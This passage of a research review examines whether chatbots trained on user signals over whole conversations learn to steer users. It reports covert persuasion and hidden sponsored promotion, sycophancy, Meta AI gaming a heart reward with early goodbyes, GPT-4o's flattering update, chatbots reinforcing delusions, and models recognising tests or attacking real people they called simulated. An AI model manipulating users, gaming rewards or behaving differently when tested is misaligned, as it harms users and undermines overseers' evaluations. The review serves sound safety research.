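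The comparison varies how often the agent earns reward, but it doesn't shorten the reward horizon. When Liu and colleagues credit a reply, they add up the belief rewards for that turn and all later ones. Apart from a correction for the average reward, this gives

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\frac{B_s-B_{s-1}}{2}=\frac{B_T-B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Suppose a listener's belief starts at −0.8. The persuader opens with a pointed question, and the belief falls to −0.9, then rises to −0.3 and finally to 0.5. The reward for the question's turn is −0.05, but the question is credited with 0.65 because its credit also includes the rewards from later turns. The agent rewarded on every turn is therefore also trained on whole conversations.

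The combined reward seems to work better because it gives the algorithm better information. The algorithm compares four attempts at the same scenario. If all four end in the same decision, it learns nothing from the final reward, but the belief changes usually still differ. To test the effect of horizon, the researchers could train two agents on belief rewards alone and, for one of them, credit each reply only with the change on its own turn. The result would still come from simulated listeners. The combined agent's rate of full acceptance varied from 45% to 75% when other models played the listener, and nobody has tried it on people.

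### Influence that users did not ask for

Most people use chatbots to get advice, a recommendation or a second opinion rather than to hear the case for a policy, so any steering happens as part of the help they asked for.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or how to deal with loneliness. Some agents had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or selling something. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit people, and the rest had no hidden aim. The agents with hidden aims also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, including flattery, guilt and fear of missing out. Before and after five to ten exchanges, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes".

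The ratings changed by 15.8 points on average, but this average ignores direction and includes people whose agent had no hidden aim, so it isn't directly comparable to the average effect of 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If half the participants' ratings had gone up by 16 points and the other half's down by 16, the average change would still be 16, with no net persuasion. People also put a slider in a slightly different place each time they use it, which adds to the average even when their views haven't changed.

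The direction of the belief changes is better evidence. Participants whose agent had a harmful aim were more likely to move towards the harmful belief, with an odds ratio of 2.01. If 30% of a comparison group moved that way, this ratio would mean 46% of the group with the harmful agent did. Shen and colleagues also ran several existing manipulation detectors on the conversations. The detectors' scores had almost no relationship to how much people's beliefs changed, so how manipulative a transcript looks may be a poor guide to its effect.

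The effect was much larger when people were choosing a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
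|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The last column gives the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

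Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to promote the sponsored books added 34 percentage points. The labels and the warning didn't reduce the effect significantly. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it less persuasive but harder to detect.

When the researchers offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, they were about as likely to keep a promoted book as any other. After learning about the promotion, around 5% switched from the book to the dollar. These results could mean that the chatbot found them books they liked, or that they hadn't cared much which book they got. In every condition, only about a third of participants kept their book, so most valued it at less than a dollar. A reward based on satisfaction or completed sales would not have revealed that the chatbot was steering people toward promoted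 books.

Salvi and colleagues used five frontier models from different companies and found no significant differences between them. A single instruction made each model effective at selling, whatever reward horizon its company had used in training.

### When sycophantic advice makes people less extreme

Unlike steering towards a sponsor, sycophancy usually isn't deliberate. The multi-turn benchmarks show that it is common but don't measure its effect on people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this effect with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, including how much to invest in shares and how much money to share with a stranger. Each participant made ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a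 chat.

The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic. It flattered people far more than it criticized them, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But it moved their choices away from that leaning. People who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those who had leaned lower chose 0.103 higher, so the gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

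Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. A person who leans one way has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so the 38% of considerations on the other side may be new to them. Two results support this. The ordinary chatbot reduced errors on questions with a correct answer, and people felt surer of their final choices.

The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap about where it was without a chat (a reduction of 0.03 standard deviations, which could be chance). So the extra sycophancy influenced people by cancelling almost all of the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect. An experiment would have found that sycophancy makes choices more extreme if it compared only the two chatbots, but no detectable effect if it compared only the sycophantic chatbot with no chat.

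Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But in PRISM-X, people gave higher ratings to conversations with more sycophantic replies, so users may like a little sycophancy and dislike a lot of it. If so, training on user satisfaction would not make an agent more and more sycophantic, whether it was trained on single replies or whole conversations.

Three minutes is too short to test the 100-round spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. The closest human evidence for mutual influence here is an experiment in which 266 people considered 50 controversial topics. Some read fixed statements, and others talked with a standard chatbot or one that had information about them. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbots' positions changed more, which narrowed the gap between them. Personalizing the chatbot increased the changes on both sides,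 and changes were especially likely to follow personal stories.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test of slow, covert influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, while the other two used an unmodified chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

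The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Since the open conversation shows that people could change their minds on this issue, stubbornness can't explain the covert chatbot's small effect.

Limited exposure is a more likely explanation for the small average effect. The chatbot could argue for the policy only when the topic came up, and people mostly use chatbots for other things. If, hypothetically, one participant in ten mentioned the policy and the covert arguments moved those people by 10 points, the average effect across the whole group would be 1 point. A small average effect therefore doesn't mean the arguments were weak. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies,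 because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate.

Tadepalli makes a related argument that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to superhuman persuaders for some time, the effects should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of them outside studies. The field experiment supports him on covert political argument, but his argument is weaker for shopping and personal advice, where steering could be common without anyone noticing. In the bookshop experiment, fewer than one in four people reported any bias when the chatbot promoted books without labels or a warning.

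### Why the effects differ so much

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting persuasive replies, Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 in three experiments | Political opinion, 0–100 | +2.32 points on open models and +0.63 on commercial ones, compared with no selection |
| Covert aims in everyday advice, Shen and colleagues | 1,035 | Agreement with a statement, 0–100 | Average change of 15.8 points in either direction; odds ratio of 2.01 for moving towards the harmful belief |
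| Promoting sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 in two experiments | Choice of a sponsored book | 61.2%, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed them first |
| Sycophantic advice, Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.22 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and −0.03 with the more sycophantic one, compared with no chat |
| Discussing controversial topics | 266 | Opinion | Little change |
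| Covert political argument, Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | Opinion on one policy | 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation |

The effects have different scales and comparison groups, so ranking them by size would be misleading. For example, selection added 2.32 points to the effect of agents that were already persuading people. The effect of those agents compared with no persuasion was three or four times as large.

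Some of the differences are real, though. The book buyers had little reason to resist, since they were choosing among titles they mostly didn't know, and the chatbot decided which ones to describe and how. In the field experiment, the chatbot argued against a view that people already held, about a subject they seldom raised. Influence seems to be easiest when users have no firm preference and depend on the agent for information, as people asking for advice usually do.

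Trajectory training that rewards sales at the end of a conversation could be expected to strongly reinforce steering shoppers like these, and their ratings wouldn't discourage it. An agent rewarded for changing political opinions would earn very little reward by waiting for the subject to come up. The covert chatbot in the eight-week field experiment followed a fixed rule, but an agent trained over long conversations could learn to bring up politics itself, perhaps by turning a question about grocery prices into one about tariffs. The experiment didn't test how users would react to that.

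## Observations of deployed chatbots trained on user signals

Most participants in those persuasion experiments talked with a chatbot because a researcher asked them to. Companies that run chatbots can observe millions of people who came with their own problems, see who returns a week later, and train on what users do, such as reacting with a heart or closing the app. But a new version of a product usually differs from the old one in several ways, and none of the live tests below compares trained agents that differ only in reward horizon.

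### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can react to a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant to earn more hearts. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one, but a heart is a clearly positive signal. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying.

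A reward model was trained on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation history. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart score. This counts as training on single replies because the heart model scores one reply at a time.

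In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model before the test | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward. The version with the highest weight on the reward sometimes answered gibberish with a goodbye, then said goodbye on every later turn.

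Users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the agent began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. This is reward gaming, because pleasant conversations had led to both the goodbyes and the hearts, and saying goodbye early raised the reward without making the conversation pleasant.

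Training on the total number of hearts in a conversation would discourage early goodbyes, which training on single replies rewards. Suppose a goodbye raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% but ends the conversation five replies early. The agent gains 0.1 percentage points on the current reply but loses five later chances of 0.1% each.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, yet the agent learned to end conversations. A reward for retention would favour nearly the opposite habits, such as asking another question or giving the user a reason to come back. The goodbyes probably shortened conversations, but Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted or how many users returned. They warn that retention is much harder to predict from a single reply.

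### Rewards for continuing and coming back

Chai, an app where people chat with fictional characters, tried rewarding continued conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled each reply by what the user did next. One label recorded whether the user kept talking, and another recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot, which received no further training, then wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

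The researchers assigned new users to one of three reward models or to a chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

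The reward model that most lengthened conversations brought back the fewest extra users. Keeping someone talking and getting them to return are different kinds of influence, and training for one may have little effect on the other. Neither conversation length nor the number of returning users shows whether people returned because they enjoyed the app or because they felt unable to stop.

Meta trained its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger one reply at a time, with fixed conversation histories (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The main reward came from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. Meta then tested longer-term effects by comparing each new version with the previous one for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both how regularly people used the chatbots and how much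 active users did with them. The largest increase in how much active users did was 19.4%.

The developers also used conversations from each release to train the next, and they switched learning algorithms after the new one produced more engagement in a live test. As with the repeated retraining described earlier, a week of user behaviour can therefore shape an agent trained on single replies. One version exposed a weakness in the reward model, which scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, although engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

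Among live products, the mental-health chatbot Ash comes closest to using long-horizon training. Its developers describe the method in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. A model predicts 39 things about the user's later behaviour from the conversation up to and including a candidate reply. These include whether the user will agree with the chatbot or report an insight in the next few messages, and whether they will return within a certain number of days. The developers ranked alternative replies by a weighted sum of 26 of these predictions and trained the chatbot to prefer the higher-ranked ones. A reply could therefore rank higher because of its predicted effect on the user days later.

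A three-week test compared the new version with the existing one, with about 6,700 users on each side. With the new version, the share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Users also expressed more positive feelings, appreciation and insight, reported more constructive action, and agreed with the chatbot more often.

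That last change is hard to interpret because agreement was one of the rewarded behaviours. The chatbot may have given better advice, or it may just have become better at getting users to agree. In earlier simulations, by contrast, users agreed less after most versions of this training, although those tests used a different starting model.

The existing version of Ash may have differed from the new one in more than its reward horizon. A better comparison would be a version trained on the same behavioural signals, but only as they appear in the user's next message. The developers also did not release versions trained on individual signals, because in simulations some drew users into rumination and others led them to disclose less. Live tests of steering will often face this problem, since the most informative version may be unsafe for vulnerable people.

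### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

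OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward it. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

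OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the rating signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. The account describes training in which the model receives a prompt, writes responses and gets a score for each. That sounds like training on single replies, and the episode fits the theory that rewards with a short horizon encourage flattery. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of a conversation each of its reward signals covered.

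Like the training, the checks before launch failed to account for sycophancy. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users in a live comparison, and their ratings, preferences between replies and usage were favourable. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. If users reward agreement, as the simulated users of Williams and colleagues did, a test based on their approval will count flattery as an improvement.

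The promised weight on long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery that users later resent, but not the contented dependence described earlier.

### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude led by researchers at Anthropic, gives some evidence of what users approve of. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

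Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The chatbot distorted beliefs mostly by validating what users already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. In some conversations it answered elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with "CONFIRMED".

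The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user appeared to have acted or made a moral judgement against their own values.

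This difference is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often recognized such actions and judgements by expressions of regret. But it also shows that a rating can reflect harm when the user already knows about it. Someone who sends a message the chatbot wrote, damages a relationship and comes back to complain knows the outcome when rating the conversation, while someone who has just become convinced that the neighbours are spying on them doesn't yet see anything to complain about.

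High ratings in this sample don't prove that disempowering replies cause approval. Only some users give ratings, and people who seek validation may rate everything generously. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the reply it scored highest from up to 32 candidates had little effect on the rate of disempowering replies, so the model neither favoured such replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

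Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. The mix of users who gave ratings may also have changed, and complaints about ordinary mistakes may have become a smaller share of the ratings as models made fewer of them. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't compare models trained in different ways.

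### Influence in both directions

A user's rating of a conversation measures whether they liked it, not who influenced whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate the direction of influence from 390,447 messages donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, many of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

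The researchers then modelled how each delusional message changes the chance of another. For the next message from either side,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{delusional})}{1-P(\text{delusional})}=\alpha+\sum_m \beta_m z_m .$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speaker's baseline rate. The sum covers two paths of influence, one from the speaker's own earlier messages and one from the other party's. On path $m$, $z_m$ rises with each delusional message and then decays, and $\beta_m$ sets the strength of its effect. The half-life is how many turns the affected speaker takes before the influence falls by half.

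| Path | Strength $\beta$ | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. After two turns, about 5% of that influence remained, compared with 18% of a chatbot's influence on a user. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

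Removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit the data significantly worse, so the chatbot's past messages helped predict the user's future ones. Chatbot influence could explain this, but so could a third factor that affects both the user's and the chatbot's messages. For example, someone who has stopped sleeping might bring up a delusion more and more often, and the chatbot might respond to it shortly before the user repeats it. The labels could also exaggerate the link. The labelling model was given each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could lead it to label an ambiguous user message as delusional.

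The sample also consists of people who had severe episodes and chose to donate their logs. Feedback between ordinary users and models was weak in PRISM-X, and data from these 19 people can't show how often a stronger loop develops. The results also don't show the chatbots' reward horizon, because a model can repeat its own earlier mistakes without ever having been rewarded for changing the user.

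### How close the live tests came to varying the horizon

| Case | Signal and what it applied to | Comparison | Outcome | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts on single replies | Same training without the heart reward | Hearts and wording | Little, but the test did not vary the horizon |
| Chai | Continuing or asking for a different reply, predicted for each reply | No reward model | Conversation length and return within 30 days | Enjoyment or compulsion |
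| Meta's characters | Annotators' preferences between single replies, plus some user signals | Previous version | Engagement over seven days | Other changes between versions |
| Ash | Predicted behaviour over several messages and days, used to rank single replies | Existing version | Return and users' messages over three weeks | Other differences in training |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings of replies, among other rewards | Earlier version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Memory, newer data and a weaker main reward |
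| Claude | Thumbs ratings, analysed by conversation | Average rating | Share of thumbs-up | Which users give ratings |
| Donated chat logs | No known training signal | Statistical model without influence from chatbot to user | Delusional messages | Self-selected users, outside events and labelling errors |

Chai came closest to varying the horizon with real users. Its label for continued conversation depended on a number $K$, the number of further messages a user had to send for a reply to count as engaging. Irvine and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Conversations were longer with $K=2$ than with $K=1$, but higher values gave no further improvement. (The paper's text has a placeholder where the size of the gain should be.)

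This could mean that a single reply has little effect on what a user does eight messages later, or that the small reward model couldn't predict that far ahead. The experiment was also limited to choosing among four replies from a chatbot that had never been trained on the label. A chatbot trained with $K=8$ might have learned strategies that rarely appeared in those replies.

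## Whether existing evaluations could detect learned steering

Finding no steering is reassuring only if the test would have detected any that existed. The Chai experiment and most other evaluations might have missed it.

An evaluation that could detect learned steering has to meet five requirements:

1. The agents are matched, so they differ only in reward horizon.
2. The conversation is a closed loop, so the user's next message depends on the agent's last reply. In a fixed transcript, an opening that makes the user more trusting can't pay off later.
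3. Someone measures the user before and after. A transcript shows what the agent wrote, which may differ from what the user came to believe.
4. The test covers the users and situations that the agent met in training. An agent that exploits 2% of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, will look normal in a test without such users.
5. The experimenter doesn't need to know the direction of steering in advance. Training favours whatever change in the user raises the reward, which might be lower standards, more trust or an easier request.

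### ImpactBench and belief tracing

Two tools from 2026 each meet some of these requirements. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) puts 809 behaviours from 26 benchmarks into one format. They include desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and harmful ones, such as claiming to understand the user better than other people do. A language model wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns. It improvised most of its messages but was given goals for certain turns, such as stressing a deadline, so that every agent faced similar pressure. A judge model then decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

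In 48,540 conversations, ten current models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. They invited the user to keep talking in all but 1.7% of the conversations that tested for it. Experts rated the user's pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled, so these results show how the models behave under stress.

ImpactBench tests for 809 behaviours, which helps when researchers don't know what an agent has learned. Training with a longer horizon might increase flattery, secrecy or dependence, and one run of the benchmark would check for all three. But ImpactBench holds only six conversations per behaviour with each model. Even if one agent showed a behaviour in all six and a matched agent showed it in none, the difference would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing 809 behaviours.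 Researchers would have to pool related behaviours or run many more conversations.

ImpactBench also measures only what agents do. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a test of whether it supports autonomy without making anyone more autonomous, and that their conversations are too short to represent slow changes in belief.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured users' beliefs instead. Participants discussed a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5, which argued against the side they leaned towards. They rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

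The ratings fell into two patterns. Forty-four people finished only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 finished about 44 points closer, after moving a long way early on and then drifting partly back. An agent trained on whole conversations gains most from an early change in belief, because that change can raise its reward on every later turn. A survey at the end would understate the change if the user had since started to drift back. If people also rated their satisfaction after every turn, researchers could see whether a shift in belief came before a rise in reward.

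Moore and colleagues point out that asking people the same question repeatedly may affect their answers. An experimenter could check this by asking some participants only at the beginning and end. The expected direction of influence was also known in advance, because GPT-5 always had a side to argue.

| Type of evaluation | Matched agents | Closed loop | User measured before and after | Covers training users and situations | Direction can be unknown |
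|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | Nearly, in the best cases | Usually | No | Often | No |
| Training experiments that look for manipulation | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No, researchers choose the temptation |
| Multi-turn sycophancy benchmarks | Not so far | In newer ones | No | No | No, they look for movement towards the user |
| ImpactBench | Not so far | Yes | No | No | Partly, through 809 named behaviours |
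| Belief tracing | Not so far | Yes | Yes, after every turn | No | No, the persuader has a side |
| Persuasion and advice experiments with people | No | Usually | Usually | No | Rarely |
| Live tests of deployed chatbots | Rarely | Yes | Behaviour only | Yes | No, companies choose a few measures |

The lack of matched agents is the easiest gap to fix, because anyone who had trained a pair could run them through the existing benchmarks. It is harder to detect steering when its direction is unknown, and no type of evaluation fully solves that problem. The house-selling experiment by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues nearly met the other requirements, but it didn't vary the training horizon.

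### How many people an experiment needs

People's beliefs shift during a conversation for many reasons besides the agent, which makes small effects hard to detect. In Shen and colleagues' everyday-advice experiment, changes in belief had a standard deviation of 22.4 points on a 100-point scale. A smaller replication that used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o found a standard deviation of 21.0, so the spread isn't limited to one chatbot.

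Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to two agents and compares their average change in belief. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the experiment needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $\sigma=22.4$, this is roughly $7{,}900/\delta^2$, so halving the difference quadruples the sample. Shen and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or $4 a person, and the table uses the same rate.

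| What one agent does to users, compared with the other | Average difference | People per arm | Pay for two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone by about 11 points | 11 | 67 | $540 |
| Moves everyone by 2 points | 2 | 2,000 | $16,000 |
| Moves 2% of users by 15 points and nobody else | 0.3 | 88,000 | $700,000 |
| The same, in a study that recruits only those 2% | 15 | 35 | $280, plus the cost of finding them |

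The CollabLLM study had 67 people for each agent and didn't measure beliefs. If it had, with this spread, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 11 points or more. That is larger than the 9.4-point average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for models instructed to persuade.

Steering that targets only a few people barely changes the average. Comparing how widely the two groups' answers vary doesn't help either, because the targeted 2% would raise the standard deviation only from 22.4 to 22.5. Recruiting the targeted people is far more efficient, since an experimenter could find 70 of them by screening about 3,500 people, a fiftieth of the 176,000 needed otherwise. But the experimenter has to know whom to look for, and an agent may pick its targets by something as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

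If people's answers to baseline questions predict 20% of the variance in how much they will change, adjusting for those answers reduces the number of participants needed by 20%. Adjusting for something measured during the conversation, such as trust at the third turn, would be a mistake because the agent may have caused it.

Two agents trained by the same method from different random starting points may affect people differently, and adding participants doesn't remove this variation. If the average effect has a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, comparing one agent of each kind leaves an uncertainty of 1.4 points in the difference, however many people take part. Training five agents of each kind would reduce that uncertainty to 0.6 points.

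### Simulators, judges and suspicious models

Simulated users make it easy to run 88,000 conversations, but the results may not apply to people. In PRISM-X, models responded to sycophancy from simulated users in the opposite way to sycophancy from people. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator could matter more than the choice of training method.

Moore and colleagues found that simulated users can respond unrealistically to persuasion. They had a persuader repeat on every turn that the proposition was true, or that it was false. This repetition moved two simulators built from ordinary language models 8 and 10 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one debate about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulated user by less than a point, while repetition moved it by 89 points. An agent trained over whole conversations with such a simulator could learn to repeat itself.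 A test with the same simulator would then show strong steering, even though the repetition might have little effect on people.

Their alternative keeps an explicit record of what the simulated user believes. For each proposition, a small Bayesian network links the main belief to three or four related ones. The belief that short videos reduce attention span, for instance, supports the belief that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message into claims, and every claim slightly raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

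This simulator moved 7 points less in response to repetition than to GPT-5. Among six persuaders, repetition ranked last with this simulator but first and second with the ordinary simulators. Changing the simulator could reverse a comparison of two matched agents in the same way.

It is less clear how closely the new simulator resembles people. A judge model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness and real ones 80. But when the researchers compared its changes in belief with those of people who started from similar beliefs, its average error was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary simulators' 0.145.

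Judges that read transcripts have a different problem, because the text may not reveal how much a person changed. The best manipulation score that Shen and colleagues tested had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of people's belief changes. Language models did better when asked to predict each participant's final rating from the starting rating and the transcript. Their predicted changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. But the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average, and assuming that nobody had changed would have been off by about 16.

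The models' predictions were least accurate when an agent used personal information to pursue a hidden aim meant to benefit the user. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the agent used personal information for a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies are easier to interpret. If so, judges will be least accurate on the subtle nudges that a safety filter would also let through.

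Even random errors by a judge make two agents look more alike than they are. ImpactBench's judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If the other 16.7% were random mistakes in both directions, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two agents would appear as less than 7 points. Errors that favour one agent's style could hide a difference completely or create a false one.

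Finally, a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that readings of the models' internal activity linked such suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. More generally, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), drawing on tests it ran before models were released, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening.

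Using real participants doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may believe they are simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

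Differences in how often the two agents infer that they are being tested, or in how they respond when they do, would bias a matched comparison. If the agent trained on whole conversations recognized tests more often and then steered less, the experiment would understate its steering. Making the test conversations similar to the training conversations offers some protection, because an agent that learned to steer in training would probably still steer in similar conversations.

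### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would extend the matched comparison described earlier by varying the reward as well as the horizon. Researchers would train four kinds of agent, and the table shows the influence each kind of training would favour.

| Reward horizon | Reward for task success | Reward for user approval |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma=0$) | Little, beyond what improves the current draft | Flattery that raises the current rating |
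| Long ($\gamma=1$) | Questions and guidance that help to finish the task | Anything that makes the user rate later replies higher |

Suppose the task is to write a short document over six turns. Training would work as follows:

1. All the agents start as copies of one model and meet the same mixture of simulated users, including a small group that rewards bad advice.
2. Each agent writes its own side of the same number of complete conversations.
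3. After every reply, a program calculates the share of a fixed list of requirements that the current draft meets, and the user gives a rating. Each agent trains on only one of these scores.
4. The algorithm credits a reply either with its own score or with the sum of its own and all later scores.

This keeps the amount of data equal, unlike in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The short-horizon agents also complete every conversation, and the algorithm ignores later scores only when it assigns credit.

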